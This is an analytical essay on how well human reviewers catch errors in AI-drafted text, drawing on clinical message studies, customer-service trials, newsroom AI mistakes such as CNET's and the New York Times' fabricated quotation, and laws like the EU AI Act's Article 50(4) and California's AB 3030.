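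More worryingly, the study also found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, while the smaller models, without special instructions, did so in 2 percent of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89 percent of drafts, and clinicians in 34 percent of replies. In the press release's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who only checks whether the draft's statements about the medicine are true could easily miss the question about pregnancy.

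Dartmouth also quotes a co-author, the physician Tim Burdick, who says better drafts could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. The study didn't measure this, and it seems optimistic, because research cited by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues puts the time clinicians spend in their inboxes at about 50 minutes a day. Burdick's guess that a draft helps much only if physicians need to edit less than 30 percent of it is more plausible, but also untested.

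### What an edit measures

An edit shows that the clinician preferred different words. Sometimes the edit corrects a fault, but often another clinician would have left the draft alone. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, 16 New York physicians rated human and AI replies. Their agreement about which drafts were usable was 0.012, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance. If one of them sends a draft unchanged and another rewrites it, the log of those choices is almost no evidence of the draft's quality.

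The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. In one of the Dutch examples, the draft advised a patient to wait three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample, and the clinician told the patient to wait four. Changing only that number in a 50-word draft would leave 98 percent of the words the same.

An unedited draft is even harder to interpret, because the draft may have been good or the clinician may not have read it. Suppose two clinics each receive 100 drafts, 20 of them faulty, and both record that clinicians edited 16 percent. At one, a clinician corrects 16 of the faulty drafts and sends the rest unchanged, so four patients receive a faulty reply. At the other, a hurried clinician adds a friendly greeting to 16 drafts without checking the contents of any, so 20 patients receive a faulty reply.

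More than a third of the doctors in the Baltimore and Washington simulation sent the faulty drafts unchanged. In the live pilots, though, clinicians rarely sent drafts as they were. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes one pilot in which clinicians used only 2.6 percent of drafts with few or no edits. This suggests that they seldom sent drafts without reading them, but it doesn't show that the drafts were good.

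As drafts improve, logs will become less informative. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) asked six clinicians at the Mayo Clinic to rate drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. The clinicians judged that about 70 percent of the drafts from two newer systems needed no editing, compared with 28 percent of Epic's. The newer systems could search the hospital's records for relevant information, which may have mattered as much as the choice of model. The researchers also excluded messages that depended on images or earlier conversations the models couldn't see.

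The clinicians in this study rated drafts and did not answer patients, and nobody timed their editing. But if 70 percent of the drafts in a working clinic needed no changes, a clinician who approved them without reading would leave much the same record as one who read every word.

The time stamps can help a little in showing whether a clinician read the message and the draft. An 80-word message and a 50-word draft take about 31 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. A clinician who sends the draft after five seconds can't have read both, unless she had opened the message earlier. A long interval doesn't show that she read them, because she may have been on the phone. The Dutch hospital required clinicians to open a draft for editing before sending it, but a clinician can click to open a draft without reading it.

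A better check is whether the clinician opened the relevant part of the patient's record before replying. If the draft says that a blood test was normal and she never looked at the result, she can't have verified it in that session. Hospitals could also have a second clinician check a random sample of unedited replies against the record. Stanford already has the draft and final reply for 146,681 messages. To measure how often clinicians catch faults in real work, a panel could identify the faults in a few hundred of the drafts they used and count how many remained in the replies.

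### Suggested replies in customer service

Customer-service software offers agents similar suggestions, with more encouraging results. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered questions about business software by chat. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies during the conversation, which agents could send, change or ignore.

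Access to the assistant increased the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. At that rate, an agent who had resolved two issues an hour would resolve 2.3, saving about four minutes on each. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most speed, and the quality of their work also improved. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

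The condition for reviewed machine text to match hand-written text, c ≥ 1 − h/e, helps explain this pattern. Suppose 10 percent of the suggestions are faulty. A beginner whose own replies are faulty 8 percent of the time has to catch only 20 percent of the bad suggestions to do as well as before, while an expert whose replies are faulty 2 percent of the time has to catch 80 percent. The study didn't measure these rates, and the quality of experts' replies could also have fallen because they accepted suggestions that were correct but less helpful than what they would have written.

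The company's measures don't show how often agents approved a false statement either. It measured quality by outcomes such as whether the agent resolved the problem and how satisfied the customer was. Serious errors should affect these figures, since a customer whose software still doesn't work will probably complain, but someone given wrong information about a contract may not find out for months.

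The study also offers some evidence that assistance doesn't erode skill. When the assistant was temporarily unavailable, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before getting it, which suggests they had learned from it. This is encouraging for beginners, who had the most to learn. The study doesn't show what happens to experts who rely on suggestions for ten years, which is closer to what concerned Bainbridge.

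The assistant used a model from the GPT-3 generation, so the size of the effect is out of date. A later randomised experiment at a meal-delivery company had similar results. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025) reports that AI suggestions made agents reply about a fifth faster and that less experienced agents again benefited most.

Drafted replies probably save more time in customer service than in clinics because customers' questions repeat. Thousands of customers have the same trouble with the same product, and the software can learn from the best agents' replies. The answer to a patient's question may depend on her last blood test and what her doctor told her earlier, so the clinician has to check the record even when there is a draft. The difference may also be partly due to who took part, since many of the support agents were beginners and most participants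 in the clinic pilots were trained professionals.

### Emotional support from Koko

The non-profit Koko lets people in distress exchange short anonymous messages with volunteers. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3 to help write about 30,000 messages to about 4,000 people. The model drafted replies, which volunteers could send, edit or replace with their own.

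Morris said that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than those that volunteers wrote alone, and that response times fell by half, to well under a minute. That left volunteers little time to think about a stranger's problem. But Koko soon withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work", because simulated empathy felt empty.

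His account caused an outcry over whether users had consented, and he then clarified that Koko had not paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge. It is therefore unclear what each user knew about the AI and when they learned it. He published no figures comparing people who knew about the AI with people who didn't, so the claim about disclosure is the impression of someone who knew the service well, not an experimental result.

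Surveys about medical messages suggest a smaller effect. In one described by Hu and colleagues, 1,455 members of a patient advisory group read replies to hypothetical messages. They preferred the AI-drafted replies whether or not they knew who had written them, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. In another study, with only five lay volunteers, replies labelled as human scored higher for empathy than those labelled as a chatbot's.

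These findings don't necessarily contradict Morris. A patient who asks about her medicine mainly wants a correct answer, and a doctor's check makes an AI draft more trustworthy. Someone who writes to Koko may want to know that another person has taken the time to reply, but a volunteer who approves a draft in 20 seconds has spent little time on it.

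## Published errors and where the check failed

Outsiders usually learn that a newsroom's check failed only when someone notices an error in a finished story. A hospital's software keeps each draft beside the reply the clinician sent, but newsrooms rarely publish comparable records. Cases found through published errors can still show who should have caught the error and what information that person had.

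### CNET's promised expert review

Between November 2022 and January 2023, the American technology site CNET published 77 short articles on personal finance written with the help of its own AI engine. Editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo wrote on the site that editors generated the outlines, then expanded and edited the AI's drafts. In an earlier post, quoted in Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023), she said that "an editor with topical expertise" had fact-checked every article.

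Futurism looked at an article on compound interest that Guglielmo had highlighted in that earlier post. It told readers that if they deposited $10,000 at 3 percent interest, they would earn $10,300 in the first year. They would earn $300. The standard formula for the balance after t years is

P(1 + r/n)ⁿᵗ,

where P is the deposit, r the yearly interest rate and n the number of times a year the bank adds interest. With yearly interest, 10,000 × 1.03 is indeed 10,300. An editor who redid the sum would have got the same figure and might have moved on, because the mistake was in the word "earn".

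Other errors in the article called for different checks. It claimed that someone who borrows $25,000 for a car at 4 percent pays a flat $1,000 in interest each year. Borrowers owe interest only on what they haven't yet repaid. On a five-year loan with monthly payments, that comes to about $916 in the first year and $2,625 in total, roughly half the $5,000 the article implied. To catch this, an editor had to know how loans work or try a loan calculator. The article also said that one-year certificates of deposit, which lock up savings for a fixed period, add interest only once. Futurism found one bank that added it daily and another that added it monthly.

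Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction* reports that CNET corrected five errors in the article less than an hour after Guglielmo's post went up. CNET then audited all 77 stories and corrected 41, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. Guglielmo said a small number needed substantial correction, while others had minor faults such as transposed numbers, incomplete company names and vague language. She didn't say how many were in each group, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*.

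These figures limit the share of faulty drafts that the editors could have caught. About 53 percent of the stories were published with a fault, so e(1 − c), the share of drafts that were faulty and got past the editors, was at least 0.53. Even if every draft had been faulty, the editors caught at most 47 percent of them. If 70 percent were faulty, they caught at most 24 percent of those. The calculation counts a shortened company name the same as bad financial advice. It also assumes that the AI made all the errors, though the editors expanded the drafts and may have added a few.

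The editors had 77 stories to check in about nine weeks, which is fewer than two per working day. Unless they had a lot of other work, that is too few to fit Futurism's suggestion that editors may stop paying attention, like safety drivers in self-driving cars, when faced with a deluge of AI text.

A lack of sources may be a better explanation. Harrison Dupré reports in *CNET's Owner Preparing to Restart Publishing AI-Generated Content* that CNET's owner, Red Ventures, later planned to add source links to the drafts, which suggests editors had previously had to find the sources themselves. In a handful of stories, the AI had also copied whole or partial sentences from other publications. Guglielmo said that either the editor hadn't used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the copying. Those two failures need different remedies, and Red Ventures said it had replaced the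 checker.

Other staff were poorly placed to catch errors. The Verge reported that few people outside CNET's small finance team knew how the AI workflow operated. Even some who knew about the tool couldn't always distinguish its stories from their colleagues' work. Readers saw the byline "CNET Money Staff" and had to hover over it to find out that AI was involved.

CNET paused the project and made the disclosure more visible. Red Ventures then planned to have an expert review board check all AI articles before Lance Davis, one of its vice presidents, gave them a final read. Davis told staff that experts had reviewed "most" of the AI articles on CNET's sister site Bankrate, "but not all of them". Of these changes, the source links seem most likely to help reviewers find faults the first editor missed. The company also planned to score how human the text sounded, which would not improve accuracy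 and could make mistakes harder to spot.

By June 2023 CNET's staff had rewritten the old stories, and the site had stopped using AI for complete articles. The new policy still allowed AI to produce explanatory material that a person "could" fact-check and edit (Engadget, *CNET's new guidelines for AI journalism met with union pushback*, 2023), wording that doesn't require anyone to do so.

### The Daily Beast's short summaries

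Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that the American news site tried using AI on a small scale to write "cheats", its 150-word news summaries. An error got through despite the trial's written safeguards.

Under its published rules, The Daily Beast requires its journalists and editors to take part at every step, trains them beforehand, tells readers about any use of AI and promises rigorous fact-checking before publication. If staff followed these rules, at least one trained journalist checked the faulty summary and missed the error.

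The rules don't define "rigorous", and the time a check takes depends heavily on the definition. An editor can read a 150-word summary in 36 seconds. Comparing it with an 800-word article adds over three minutes, and finding out whether the article itself is right could take an hour. The same rules list speed among the site's core ethical standards and allow AI only when journalists expect it to produce better work more quickly. If a journalist needs ten minutes to write a summary by hand, checking an AI summary against the article still saves time, but one phone call could use up the time saved.

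Reporters at Bergens Tidende check summaries of their own stories, but an editor who didn't report a story has to read it before checking the summary. Politico's summaries are also hard to check because they change so fast that editors can barely keep up, according to MediaPost's *AI Fail Politico Tool Generates Factual Errors*.

Keeping a trial small limits the damage from errors, but the publisher also needs to decide in advance what result would end it. In December 2025, Washington Post journalists complained of errors in the paper's new AI-generated podcasts. The paper kept the podcasts going and told TheWrap that this was how companies develop digital products. That may be true of software, but improving the next version does little for listeners who have already heard a false report.

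### Gannett's unread match reports

In August 2023 the American newspaper chain Gannett began publishing articles about high-school games that a program called Lede AI wrote from box scores, tables of basic game statistics. Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) reports that the Columbus Dispatch and other Gannett papers ran dozens of them within days. One described a football game as a "close encounter of the athletic kind" and named no players. According to Duffy's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*, a soccer article printed unfilled template blanks where the two teams' mascots should have been.

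Probably no one read the soccer report before publication. According to Futurism, a Gannett executive had promised two months earlier that the company would not publish AI content "automatically, without oversight". But automatic publishing was one of the product's selling points. Awful Announcing quotes a claim on Lede AI's website that the software writes hundreds of briefs in seconds and publishes them to the customer's site.

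Staff at Richland Source, the local news publisher behind the software, had edited every story it wrote for six to eight weeks before letting it publish stories about late-night games unattended. According to Nieman Lab, the company claimed that it and seven other news organisations had since published more than 20,000 articles with no inaccuracies. If someone had checked every article, the true error rate would almost certainly be below 0.015 percent (3 ÷ 20,000), but the claim is much weaker if the company only waited for complaints.

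Lede AI's chief executive told WNYC Studios' *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle* that its stories are accurate as long as the data is. That may well be true of the scores, but a story with the right score can still contain an awkward phrase or an empty blank. The blanks probably appeared because the data for those schools didn't include mascots. If so, Richland Source's tests couldn't have revealed the problem, and Gannett needed to run its own tests with its own teams.

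A simple rule can stop any story that still contains a blank. An editor who spent one minute on each could also have read the first 50 reports in less than an hour. Reading them together would have made problems with the style easier to notice, because a strange phrase can look like a joke until it appears in several stories.

Readers found the faults within days and mocked them on social media. Gannett paused the project and had to recheck every story, according to Engadget's *USA Today's publisher had to update all of the sports posts*. The company therefore had to do most of the reading it had tried to avoid, but after publication. The faults were harmless, unlike Quakebot's false earthquake report. A wrong score would have misled more people, but fewer would have noticed it and nobody would have shared it to mock it.

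### The Sun-Times reading list

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times carried a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of them were made up but attributed to real authors, including the novelist Isabel Allende. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI to help compile the list for King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the supplement too.

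Buscaglia told the news site 404 Media that he usually checked what AI gave him but hadn't done so this time. The Sun-Times newsroom had neither written nor approved the supplement. A representative of the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said the company had wrongly assumed that the supplier had an editorial process for this kind of material.

The writer, the supplier and the newspaper could each have looked up the titles in about ten minutes. But three parties that rely on each other to check can do a much worse job than one that knows it is the only one checking. The newspaper also had less information than the writer, because the finished pages it received did not indicate how he had made the list.

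Readers noticed the invented books within two days. King Features ended its work with Buscaglia, and the Sun-Times said it would require its own editors to review such material. The newspaper is the right place for a final check, since readers see its name on the front page and have probably never heard of King Features. Someone will still have to look up the books, because the descriptions of the invented ones were plausible.

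### An AI summary in quotation marks

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times published a false quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party. It described members of Parliament who had switched parties as "turncoats" who should resign their seats that night and run in by-elections. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the paper's Canada bureau chief had put it in her article.

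Press Gazette's *AI journalism mistakes* (2026), a running list from the British trade publication, gives the invented remark and the real one that replaced it. In the real one, Poilievre said constituents should be able to petition to throw such members out. The invented quotation had him calling for resignations instead, so unless he had also called for them elsewhere, the passage would have been wrong even as a paraphrase.

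The Times already had a rule against using AI to write articles. In January, Zach Seward, its editorial director of AI initiatives, told TheWrap that the published article was a "red line". He said that using AI for research didn't raise the same ethical questions as using it for writing. That distinction is reasonable for analysing large collections of documents, which he was mainly talking about. But reporters copy quotations from their research into their articles word for word, so a sentence generated by an AI research tool can appear in the newspaper even if nobody used AI to write the article.

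The editors' note on the corrected article says the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned". That is fair, since as far as is known, only she knew the words came from an AI tool. An editor reading the article would have seen a fluent quotation attributed to a named speaker and a speech in March, and would have had to ask for the transcript to catch the error. Editors can't do that for every quotation in a daily newspaper, but they could ask reporters to attach a link or recording for any quotation the reporters didn't hear themselves.

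A reader made the quickest check, questioning the quotation on Bluesky the next day, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The Times didn't correct it until 1 May, 16 days later. The bureau chief may never have seen the reader's reply to her post. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* adds that the quotation had also appeared in print, which an online correction can't change.

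In May the Times reminded its freelancers not to submit material that AI had generated or changed. A spokesperson told Setty (2026, *Erroneous AI*) that the reminder was unrelated to recent events. The reminder wouldn't have prevented this error, because the bureau chief is a staff member.

Two other cases from 2026 show why the same check doesn't work for every research tool. According to The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer whose AI tool copied*, an editor at the technology site Ars Technica published invented quotations attributed to a developer's blog. The blog had blocked ChatGPT, which probably made them up from the editor's prompt and the web address. As with Poilievre, opening the source would have exposed the error. But the freelancer in the title, Alex Preston, apparently didn't know that his tool had taken passages from a Guardian review of the same novel, so he had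 no source to open and needed a plagiarism checker instead. A reader noticed the overlap.

### Two Enfields

Times Intelligence Media Group runs 15 British local news sites. According to Press Gazette, its London News North site reported that a school in Enfield would become apartments for seniors. Enfield is a borough of north London, but the school was in Enfield, Connecticut, and the story appeared to come from a newspaper there. Standard Liverpool covered a permit for a mill in Utah, apparently because the company involved, Anfield Energy, shares its name with a district of Liverpool. Tribune Cambridge wrote about a new release by a Canadian folk singer within two hours of a news site in Cambridge, Ontario, covering it.

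The group's terms and conditions say that professional editors or journalists review and approve all material before publication. These stories would have been easier to check than those in the cases above, because several named or linked to the original source. Even without opening a link, a Liverpool editor could have questioned why local readers would care about a mill in Utah.

James Cracknell, who edits several local newspapers in north London, spotted the Enfield story. He told Press Gazette that either nobody was checking the articles or the people checking them were "completely clueless". Or somebody may have clicked "approve" without reading, which would make the terms technically true but useless to readers. Other articles on London News North contained the subheading "Inverted Pyramid Structure". This is a journalists' term for putting the most important facts first, so it looks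 like part of the instructions given to the AI.

Press Gazette found six of these mix-ups, but the error rate is unknown because the sites may have published thousands of stories. An AI detector that Press Gazette helped develop classified all the mixed-up stories as mainly AI-written. Even if the detector was wrong, the mix-ups are evidence against the claim of human review, because a careful editor should have caught them whether a person or an AI wrote the stories.

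The sites don't seem to have changed anything as a result. Press Gazette's e-mail to London News North bounced, and the parent company didn't reply. Each site gets an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 visits a month, so few readers are likely to notice a mistake, and those who do may have no one to report it to.

### What published errors can't show

Outsiders found the errors at CNET, Gannett, the Sun-Times, the New York Times and Times Intelligence. Case reports therefore over-represent the kinds of error that outsiders can see, such as books that don't exist. CNET's audit gives some idea of how many errors stay hidden. Critics had found fault with one of the 77 stories, or 1.3 percent, before the audit began. Editors then checked all 77 and found faults in 53 percent. Many of the additional faults were minor, but some needed substantial correction and had been online for weeks.

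Press Gazette's list includes an opinion column that the Mississippi Free Press published in April 2026 and later found to have been written by AI under a false identity. The editor saw nothing odd in the column and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match the author's. If the names had matched, the impostor might still be writing for the site.

Errors that reviewers catch before publication usually leave no public trace. Suppose one newsroom has 100 faulty drafts and catches 95, while another has ten and catches five. Both publish five faulty stories, so outsiders can't tell from the published errors that the first newsroom's catch rate is 95 percent and the second's is 50 percent.

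Published errors don't always lead to a correction. The American newspaper chain McClatchy uses an AI tool to rewrite its reporters' stories for different audiences. In April 2026, one of these versions in the Sacramento Bee mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused the politician Eric Swalwell of sexual assault. According to Setty, the reporters who wrote the original story had reviewed the new version and missed the mistake. Reviewers who know the material can still miss errors, especially when several anonymous accounts resemble each other. The paper removed the sentence without publishing a correction. McClatchy says an editor merely found it unclear who had made a statement, so a count of errors would depend partly on whose description one accepts.

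Press Gazette describes its list as "some of the main examples" and asks readers to report cases it has missed. The list is useful for finding out how checks fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted stories there are. Russell and colleagues found AI use disclosed in hardly any of the flagged newspaper articles they read. If a newspaper corrects an article that didn't disclose AI use, readers will presumably blame the reporter.

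People make plenty of errors without AI, too. Engadget corrected its own article about CNET's new policy, which had misdescribed how the rewritten stories appeared on the page. Vice's article gives the length of CNET's correction as 163 words in the headline and 167 in the text. CNET's 77 AI-assisted stories were about 1 percent of what it published in those months. CNET didn't report a similar audit of the other roughly 7,600 stories, so it is impossible to say how much worse the AI-assisted ones were.

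Studies that compare correction rates for AI-assisted and hand-written news are hard to find. Counting published corrections would be misleading, because editors and critics may examine AI-assisted stories more closely. Researchers would do better to take a random sample of both kinds on similar subjects and have people check them without knowing which stories were AI-assisted. If 1 percent of one group and 2 percent of the other had a serious error, researchers would need about 2,300 stories from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Checking them all at 12 minutes a story would take about 920 hours.

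## Who answers for a reviewed text: law, contracts and readers

Organisations often promise the public that a person reviews what their software writes. In the European Union and California, that review can also exempt an organisation from a legal duty to tell readers or patients that AI wrote the text.

### The EU's exception for reviewed text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act covers organisations that use AI to write or alter text and publish it to inform people about matters of public interest. They must disclose that AI produced or altered the text, unless both the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

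The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act shortly before then but didn't delay this rule. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2026), the only extra time under Article 50 is for makers of AI systems that were already on the market, who have until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. Publishers don't have to label AI text they published before August. An article that AI wrote in July but the publisher released in September needs either a label or a proper review.

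A publisher that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a local publisher with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €60,000.

The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly enough to include economic and financial developments that people may want to debate. The earnings story about the hypothetical manufacturer would probably fall under Article 50(4) if a language model drafted it. A template version probably wouldn't, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. A chatbot's news summary that only one user can see doesn't count as published, and neither does private professional correspondence. Article 50(4) therefore doesn't cover the answer an investor gets when she asks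 an assistant whether her dividend is safe, although nobody has reviewed it. Another part of Article 50 requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI.

### What counts as a review

Under the European Commission's guidelines, human review means that people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text, including at least its facts. Editorial control means that somebody such as an editor-in-chief has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it in practice. Spell-checking, automated review and "cursory editorial approval" don't qualify, nor does merely having an editorial policy. For example, an AI-written article doesn't qualify if another AI reviews and edits it and a person then checks only the grammar.

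A nominal check therefore doesn't meet the test. At Mediahuis, where one AI agent writes routine news and another checks the facts, the human reviewer would have to check the facts too. If she relied on the fact-checking agent's warnings, the publisher would probably need to add a label.

The guidelines don't set a minimum time for a review or a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. In the Baltimore and Washington experiment, qualified doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. An equally qualified editor could examine an article in good faith, miss a serious error and still meet the terms of the exception. The law would be hard to write differently, since a regulator can't know in advance which errors a reviewer will miss, but under the current rules an unlabelled article may be no more accurate than a labelled one.

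Checking the facts in a text also doesn't reveal what it leaves out. Yu and colleagues use Article 50(4) as an example of governance that treats human approval as evidence of editorial control. They argue that approval is poor evidence if a journalist's AI tools have already determined which sources she sees.

The exception also ends if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. If an editor approves a story and AI then rewrites it for teenagers, radio listeners and specialists, the publisher has to review or label each new version. This closes a loophole, and it makes unlabelled personalised news expensive. Reviewing five versions of each of 100 stories, at five minutes per version, would take almost 42 hours of staff time a day.

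The person or company with editorial responsibility must bear ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and readers must be able to find their identity and contact details easily. These details can appear in a website's terms and conditions. They tell readers whom to complain to, but not who reviewed the article or what that person checked. Readers of London News North could not find out whom to complain to when Press Gazette's e-mail to the site bounced.

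The guidelines are an interpretation, and courts may read the Act differently. The European Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July but said they would apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page now lists them as adopted and offers translations.

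### What a publisher has to prove

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in a process organised by the Commission's AI Office. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Some of them make AI systems and don't publish news. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have assessed the Code as adequate, so signing it gives a publisher a recognised way to show that it complies.

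The first draft, which the European Commission (2025) published in December, would have required publishers to record the date of each text's review and a reference to the approved version, such as a file name or web address. The final Code from the European Commission (2026) drops both requirements and explicitly exempts signatories from documenting individual reviews.

Media companies subject to editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a policy that names the person or company with editorial responsibility and describes their review staff and procedures. They may choose to record more.

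Newsrooms had some good reasons to resist a compulsory log. It would have taken time, and a government inspector who could demand editorial records might have learned about a newspaper's sources. The Code says that its requirements must not affect media freedom or the protection of sources. A log would also have been weak evidence, as the records from clinics show.

Still, even a simple record of approval dates could have exposed the worst cases. If one editor had approved 52 articles in one day, careful checks of 12 minutes each would have taken her more than ten hours. Without dates, an inspector may find only a policy, an editor's name and her claim that she reads everything.

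The Code's requirements also don't fully match the Commission's guidelines, under which an editorial policy alone doesn't prove that a review took place. A publisher could have all the paperwork the Code requires and still break the law. Under the Code itself, following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, but an authority would need another way to find out what happened to a particular article, such as asking the reviewer which documents she compared with the draft. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the authorities, but a reader who sees no label may have no reason to suspect that AI wrote the text.

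Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television doubts that the exception will work well in practice. She took part in the working groups on the Code, according to the Reuters Institute. The rule has not been in force long enough to show whether authorities will investigate such cases.

### California's patients and New York's readers

California passed a similar exception for medical messages in 2024. Under Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must say so and explain how the patient can reach a human. These requirements don't apply to messages about appointments or bills. They also don't apply if a licensed or certified health professional has "read and reviewed" the message.

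Most of the drafted replies described earlier would qualify if the clinician read them. The law doesn't require her to open the patient's record, check the facts or change anything. In California, the doctors who missed the child's ketoacidosis in the simulation could have sent the parent the same dangerous advice without mentioning AI, as long as they had read the draft.

Requiring a licence adds accountability, because a doctor who sends careless advice can face her licensing board. A company that holds editorial responsibility under the EU rule has no such licence to lose. The patient also knows which clinician sent the message and can reply to her. But the clinician's schedule limits how much attention she can give a message, and her employer usually sets that schedule.

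The FAIR News Act, a bill introduced in New York in early 2026, would require news organisations to label content that generative AI had substantially written. A human employee with editorial control would also have to review and approve it before publication. In the EU, a publisher can choose between a label and a review, but under New York's bill readers would learn about the AI even if an editor had carefully checked the text.

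This would remove the incentive to claim a review to avoid a label. It would also raise harder constitutional questions, since American courts are wary of laws governing what newspapers print or how they edit. People could also disagree about what "substantially" means. A reporter who writes an article from an AI summary might say she wrote all of it, even if the software selected every fact.

### Two tools at Politico

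Employees can also demand human review through a contract. The PEN Guild union represents about 250 people at the American news organisation Politico. Its contract required the company to give staff 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would substantially affect their jobs, and to negotiate over it. The union accused Politico of breaking the contract with two AI tools.

One of them, LETO, wrote summaries of live political events for Politico's website. MediaPost's *AI Fail*, relaying Nieman Lab's reporting on the transcript of an arbitration hearing in July 2025, says LETO's factual and spelling errors appeared on the home page. Editors had control over the summaries but could barely keep up with them.

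Paying subscribers used the other tool, Report Builder, to produce reports on niche policy subjects from Politico's archive. These reports also contained false statements. Deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz argued that Politico's usual editorial standards didn't apply because Report Builder was "outside the newsroom". He said he would not publish a report as an article "because it's not an article".

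This distinction makes some sense. A subscriber who requests a report knows that software is producing it, and no editor could read each one before delivery. The EU rule makes a similar distinction, since a text that only one user can see isn't published. But subscribers pay for Politico's reporting and may use it to advise clients, so a false statement can do them the same harm whether the company calls the text an article or a report.

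Politico's policy makes the argument harder to defend. It requires human oversight and journalistic ethics if "Politico or its employees" use AI to help with newsgathering, which includes collecting and organising information. That wording covers the whole company, so moving a tool to another department doesn't obviously exempt it. Politico could more plausibly have argued that writing a report from an archive isn't newsgathering, though the software has to collect and organise information to do it.

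In late November 2025 the arbitrator ruled for the union on both tools. Politico had introduced them without the notice and negotiation the contract required, and without adequate human oversight. The arbitrator also concluded that AI, as Politico had used it, could not yet match people's accuracy and accountability.

The two tools failed in different ways. Report Builder had no reviewer, while LETO's editors were allowed to correct summaries but had too little time to do so. More notice wouldn't have given them that time, but they could have warned the company before the launch. Unlike a public law, a contract also protects only the people who signed it. A subscriber who relied on a false report couldn't use the union's agreement to get her money back.

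### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can be liable for a wrong answer even if no employee has seen it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of their ticket being issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied later. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after the trip. The chatbot's answer had linked to that policy.

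In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, giving someone false information without taking reasonable care. The airline had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

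The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a customer who lost money after relying on a company's statement about its own prices. A newspaper reader who believes a false summary would usually have a weaker claim. But the decision undermines the idea that no one can answer for a text unless a human has reviewed it. Air Canada owned the website, chose the software and could have tested it.

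Liability alone gives companies little reason to review every answer. Suppose a check costs $1.50 and one answer in 10,000 leads to a successful claim for $650. Claims then cost an average of 6.5 cents per answer. Reviewing everything would pay for itself only if more than one answer in about 430 led to a claim that the reviewer would have prevented. Testing the chatbot's answers about refunds and correcting them once would be much cheaper. Many customers who get a wrong answer will never sue, so the company may see less value in even that work than its customers would get from it.

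### The reviewer as a crumple zone

People may blame a reviewer for mistakes she had little chance of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". She compares the human operator, who absorbs the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

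She developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The Air France pilots had to take over when ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Public accounts of accidents tend to focus on the last person who could have prevented them and overlook the people who designed that person's job.

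LETO's editors could easily have ended up in this position, since their employer could point to their authority over summaries they had no time to read. The contractor who must approve 300 answers an hour is an even clearer case, because 12 seconds per answer is too little time to check anything that requires a source. If one answer harms a customer, the record will show that she approved it but not which manager set the target.

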